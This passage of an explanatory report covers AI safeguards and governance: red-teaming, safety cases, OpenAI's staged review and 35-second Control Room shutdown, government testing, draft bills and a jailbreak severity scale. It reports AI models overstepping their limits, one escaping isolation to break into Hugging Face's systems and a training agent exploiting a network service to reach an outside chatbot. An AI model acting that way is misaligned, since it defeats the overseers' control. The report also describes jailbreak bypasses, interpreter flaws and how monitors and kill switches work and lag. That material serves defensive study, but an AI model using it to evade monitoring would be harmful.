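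Stricter checks also exclude more honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them with criminal intentions, and the check turns away 90 per cent of the criminals and 10 per cent of the honest applicants. It keeps out 90 criminals and 990 honest people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage each criminal could do and how much those honest applicants lose by using the ordinary model.

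Those losses probably fall most heavily on students, volunteers and people in poorer countries. A company can easily afford a hardware key and a subscription, but a volunteer who maintains a charity's website may not be able to. A user's country can matter too, even though hospitals in excluded countries have to defend themselves against the same criminals. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users*, reports that OpenAI also restricts access for higher-risk organisations and jurisdictions. When OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that wanted its latest models, Forrester expected the company to accept documents only from permitted countries (*OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*).

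A company could also combine verification with filtered training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could leave dangerous knowledge out of its model and let trusted users connect the model to a separate database that contains it. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, and this weakness would become useful as long as the company controlled the database.

### What red-teamers still have to check

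CaMeL comes closest to removing the need for red-teamers to try thousands of attack wordings. If its interpreter works as designed, no wording in an email can add a step to the plan, so testers need to examine the interpreter, the policies and the connections between agents instead. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes treated untrusted text as trusted after a program inserted it into a longer text. They also found that its error messages could leak information when the agent retried a failed plan. They recommend proving such software correct and used the proof checker Lean to verify their own interpreter.

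Filtering dangerous facts out of the training data makes it less important to find every wording that might extract them, because a model cannot reveal what it never learned. Testers still have to check what the filters missed, how much retraining the model can withstand, and what it can do with documents that a user supplies.

Developers who use classifiers still need red-teaming, because they can learn how often a classifier fails only by having people and programs attack it. Those attacks should cover the finished product. In Anthropic's first bounty, one entry looked like a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had detected the harmful answer. An error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the detection.

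Companies that rely on verified access could test it in the same way, by hiring people to apply with false documents, borrow members' accounts or buy access from resellers. The share of attempts that succeed would be a better guide to the programme's security than how much information applicants must provide.

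## Approval before release, safety cases and shared standards

Developers choose their own technical safeguards, and in the United States they also largely decide whether those safeguards are good enough for release. Some proposals would require developers to justify that decision in writing, or let a government test the model first and block its release if necessary. Others would give companies and officials a common way to grade jailbreaks, or replace some testing with mathematical proof.

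### What a safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised and defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A red-team report lists what testers tried and found, but a safety case also has to explain why those findings, together with other evidence, support a claim about how the system will behave in use.

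To claim that a model gives no serious help with cyberattacks, a developer must first define "serious help", for example as enabling attackers to do something they could not do with widely available tools. The developer then divides the claim into sub-claims and provides evidence for each.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows which dangerous tasks the model can do without safeguards | Security experts test an unprotected version | The experts fail to draw out the model's full ability |
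| Attackers rarely get past the safeguards | Adaptive red-teaming, with the testers' time, skill and access stated | Attackers use methods that the testers did not try |
| Monitoring stops most successful attackers before they do serious harm | Testers carry out realistic misuse without warning the monitoring team | The attack takes hours and the review takes days |
| The safeguards stay in place | Security audits, and new tests after each change | Someone steals the model's parameters, or an update weakens a guard |

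If the first set of tests shows that the unprotected model cannot do anything dangerous, the developer needs no further argument. Otherwise the case depends heavily on the second sub-claim, which red-team results are used to support.

Suppose red-teamers make 3,000 independent attempts and all fail. By the rule of three, the success rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent. If real attackers make 10,000 attempts a month, about ten could succeed. If the covert exercises suggest that monitoring stops 80 per cent of successful attackers in time, that leaves about two serious cases a month, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

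This calculation assumes that real attackers use much the same methods as the testers. It also assumes that people skilled enough to get past the safeguards are no better than others at avoiding detection, which is doubtful. A safety case requires the developer to state both assumptions, so a reviewer can challenge them.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. *Safety Cases*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that safety cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but also lists open questions about how to write and use them. One difficulty is deciding how much protection is enough. All members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have published safety frameworks that name advanced cyberattacks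 as a key risk. However, the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that members can find it hard to set thresholds for that risk and develop measures against it.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. There is no direct evidence yet that writing a safety case makes a model harder to manipulate.

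### Staged review at OpenAI

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described its review process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company had tightened the process after one of its research models escaped from an isolated test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The table is based on a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

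| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in their ordinary work | The model's own training to behave as intended, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | The model's own training, classifiers and investigations after the event |

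OpenAI moves a model to the next stage only if both the model and its safeguards pass a safety review. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

During research, OpenAI keeps its most advanced models off the internet and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of this isolation. It then tests whether a model tries to evade security restrictions and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves. After these tests, employees try the model on real work, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Before public release, OpenAI runs automated attacks on the model and reviews the warnings that its monitors raised during employee use. For the most capable models, it also brings in outside testers.

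The internal stage gives OpenAI a chance to find problems while relatively few people have access. It is less useful for finding jailbreaks, because most employees use the model for work and have no reason to trick it into helping with a crime. The review still relies on red-teaming to find jailbreaks.

OpenAI also makes the final decision itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders, who also want to sell the product, accept or reject this advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

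CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". None of the six earlier red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues surveyed had led a developer to withhold its model. The decision is evidence that internal review can stop a release, but it does not show how reliably the review identifies models that are easy to manipulate.

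### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping models during research, which it describes in *Control Room*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains how it works:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
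3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. The software finds that it does not, and refuses the request.

The process takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores permissions instead of checking them at every request. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the system recovers.

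The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the job. A faster switch would have helped little unless someone had decided to use it sooner. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

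Control Room covers research jobs, while OpenAI has separate arrangements for withdrawing its public models. Control Room therefore offers little protection against a customer who jailbreaks ChatGPT. OpenAI's figure measures speed, not how many dangerous jobs the system has stopped.

### Government testing by agreement

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, ten days before the government's action against Claude Fable 5. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published by the White House, the administration says it refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order sets up voluntary channels for developers to work with the government. The law firm Alston & Bird notes in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* that the order expressly disclaims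 any authority to require a licence or advance clearance for AI models. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR expects some disagreement over the 30 days allowed for voluntary review but considers a voluntary framework a workable start.

OpenAI soon said it would take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Later in June the administration asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, to have access approved customer by customer. A company can legally decline such a request but may not feel free to when the government has just used export controls to take a competitor's model offline. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their analysis of the order "AI Governance by Phone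 Call" (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*).

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic made four commitments to the US government:

- It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers.
- It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response.
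- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation across the industry.

Anthropic set no deadlines for these commitments and no penalty for breaking them, although it also called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. The first commitment extends an existing practice. The US government and the UK AI Security Institute had both tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and Amazon's researchers still found a bypass within days. Government testing may have prevented worse problems, but this case gives no evidence that early access alone can prevent a dispute like the one in June.

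### The bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main bill on advanced AI before Congress. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential alternative that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

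Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the companies and their models periodically. If they found an imminent risk of this kind, they would have to report it within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rule would stop a company from paying for a favourable verdict, but if companies could choose their evaluators, a strict evaluator might still lose the next contract.

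*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and officials would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 in a single day. The draft would also override some state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic defended the bill as sensible policies that it had openly advocated since June.

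A high threshold protects companies from arbitrary orders, which Anthropic complained about in June. But it can miss a common form of misuse, in which many people use a model to commit smaller crimes. If a model helped 10,000 criminals steal $50,000 each, even the combined losses would be $500 million, half of what the draft requires.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes an approach modelled on the rules for nuclear sites and dangerous pathogens. Government agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies, much as Pentagon staff oversee work in weapons factories. None of these proposals is law, so nobody can yet measure their effects.

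### Whether approval should be compulsory

Supporters of mandatory approval argue that a company under commercial pressure should not be the only judge of its own tests. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, because their abilities may be new, their risks are less well understood, and governments have relevant expertise and sensitive data. OpenAI also wants mandatory national rules based on what a model can do. The argument is stronger for open-weight models because nobody can withdraw them after release.

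One objection to review before release is the delay. Sebastian Raschka estimates that in December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. A 30-day review would use up about a third of that lead, and the defenders of hospitals and banks could not use the new model during the review. The delay does less harm if trusted defenders get access during the review, as Anthropic's Glasswing partners did with Mythos 5.

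Approval delays may matter more after release. Developers often need to change a classifier within hours of learning about a new jailbreak. If each change needed approval, attackers could use the jailbreak for longer. A regulator could avoid this by letting companies tighten safeguards immediately and requiring approval only when they relax them, but tighter safeguards can also block legitimate work, as they did with Fable 5.

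Critics also doubt that regulators have enough expertise. Few people can judge a subtle attack on a frontier model, and AI companies can pay them more than governments do. The dispute over Fable 5 partly supports this concern, because officials restricted the model over a report that outside experts considered minor. But by Anthropic's own account, specialists at the Commerce Department's testing body thought highly of the safeguards, so the department may have had the expertise and failed to use it in time. The nuclear-style proposal would draw on the national laboratories and on defence, intelligence and health agencies, which would help more with judging weapons risks than with finding jailbreaks.

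The most serious objection to approval before release is that it may rest on the same kind of red-teaming as the company's own decision. A government team of 20 people testing a model for eight hours a day over 30 days would spend 4,800 hours on it, while a million users each spending one minute trying to manipulate the released model would spend more than 16,000. A regulator who sees a clean result learns no more about untested attacks than the company would, and the public may wrongly treat the approval as a guarantee.

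Approval is still useful despite this objection. Government testers have no product to sell, may know about attacks that the company does not, and can insist on changes before release. They can also ask for evidence other than failed attacks, such as proof that an agent cannot make payments without permission. But approval adds little if the regulator only reads the company's report or repeats its tests.

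Some organisations prefer to start with agreed technical practices. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute hopes to help establish practices that could later become formal standards, and does not want to impose requirements on developers. FAR.AI's minimal standard for jailbreak resistance is one existing candidate, although it sets a deliberately low bar.

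### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The suspension of Fable 5 showed that companies and officials had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system that grades jailbreaks by how much capability they provide, how broad they are and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Anthropic was developing such a scale with its Glasswing partners and had published an early draft after Fable 5 returned. The draft covers only cybersecurity and uses four criteria.

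| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools provide | The model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The method works on a single software flaw | The method works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs great skill with language models and many attempts | The method works almost immediately, with little skill |
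| Discoverability | Finding the method takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret | The method is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

An assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor may then raise the level, for example if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

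Suppose a user rewords a request and gets a model to list security flaws in a garden centre's old online shop. The method is on a public forum, works on the first attempt and finds many kinds of flaw, so it would score highly for discoverability, ease and breadth. But free scanning software also detects every one of these flaws, so the method's capability gain is zero and its level is CJS-0. If the same method found serious flaws that no other tool could find, its capability gain would be high, and the other three scores would raise its level.

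Developers would use the level to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic says it would begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. A common scale could also help a government decide when to intervene, although officials would still have to choose the level at which to act.

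The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains. A CVSS base score normally stays the same over time because it describes the flaw, including how an attacker can reach it and what damage it allows. A jailbreak's score can change because it depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw, even though Log4Shell's CVSS base score is still 10.

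A jailbreak is also harder to score consistently than a software flaw. Engineers can usually reproduce a flaw exactly, whereas a jailbreak may work on one attempt in twenty and stop working after an update. Assessors must also compare it with what other models can do, which changes every few months.

The rule about capability gain would have favoured Anthropic in June, because weaker models in Anthropic's tests matched what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Officials also worried about what else the bypass might unlock, and the scale can reflect that worry only if someone tries the bypass on harder tasks before scoring it.

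It also matters who scores the jailbreaks. Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide on their own when to fix the problems. A shared scale would make these disputes more specific, but a company could still give its own model's jailbreaks low scores. Anthropic's draft gives worked examples but no trial in which independent assessors score the same jailbreaks, so there is no evidence yet that assessors would agree or that companies would fix serious jailbreaks faster.

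### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious kind of evidence in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want developers to prove that a system will stay within stated safety limits. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A specification states, also in mathematical terms, which effects are acceptable.
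- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

For an AI system that controls the gates of a reservoir, the world model would describe how rain, river flow and gate positions change the water level. The specification might limit the chance of the water passing a certain height in any year to less than one in 100,000. The verifier would have to prove that the system meets this limit for every pattern of rainfall the model allows. Unlike a red team, it would not have to try the patterns one by one.

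The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If the engineers forgot to include in the model that fallen trees can jam a gate, the proof would still be valid but the reservoir might flood. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want world models that represent uncertainty explicitly and that people can inspect.

Critics such as Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), object that nobody can write realistic models and specifications for the harms that matter most. Dickson points out that a proof applies to a mathematical description, not to the physical world. A water level can be specified as a number, but to specify "gives no serious help with cyberattacks", developers would have to define serious help and model what any reader might do with any answer. Amer and colleagues' theorem also shows that if the definition is undecidable, no guard can enforce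 it exactly on a model that can produce any text.

Supporters reply that a specification does not have to cover everything people value. Developers can begin with narrow systems, make cautious assumptions where they are uncertain, and use AI to draft models and specifications for people to check. They can also restrict a powerful system to outputs that a verifier can assess, such as a control program for the reservoir, instead of free conversation. This reply is convincing for machinery and some software, but it leaves out the general-purpose chatbots that most jailbreakers attack.

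AI has since made the third part much easier. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, found by about 10,000 of its agents. A shortage of people who can write long formal proofs is therefore a much weaker objection than it was in 2024. But mathematicians had stated the Navier–Stokes problem precisely long before the agents solved it, whereas nobody has stated as precisely what a chatbot must never help with, and AI that is better at writing proofs cannot provide that statement.

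Some evidence suggests that the approach works for small parts of a system. Garby and colleagues verified their agent's interpreter with a proof checker, and the agent resisted all but two attacks, both using a false bill. The proof covered how the interpreter handled data, but its specification did not require bills to be genuine.
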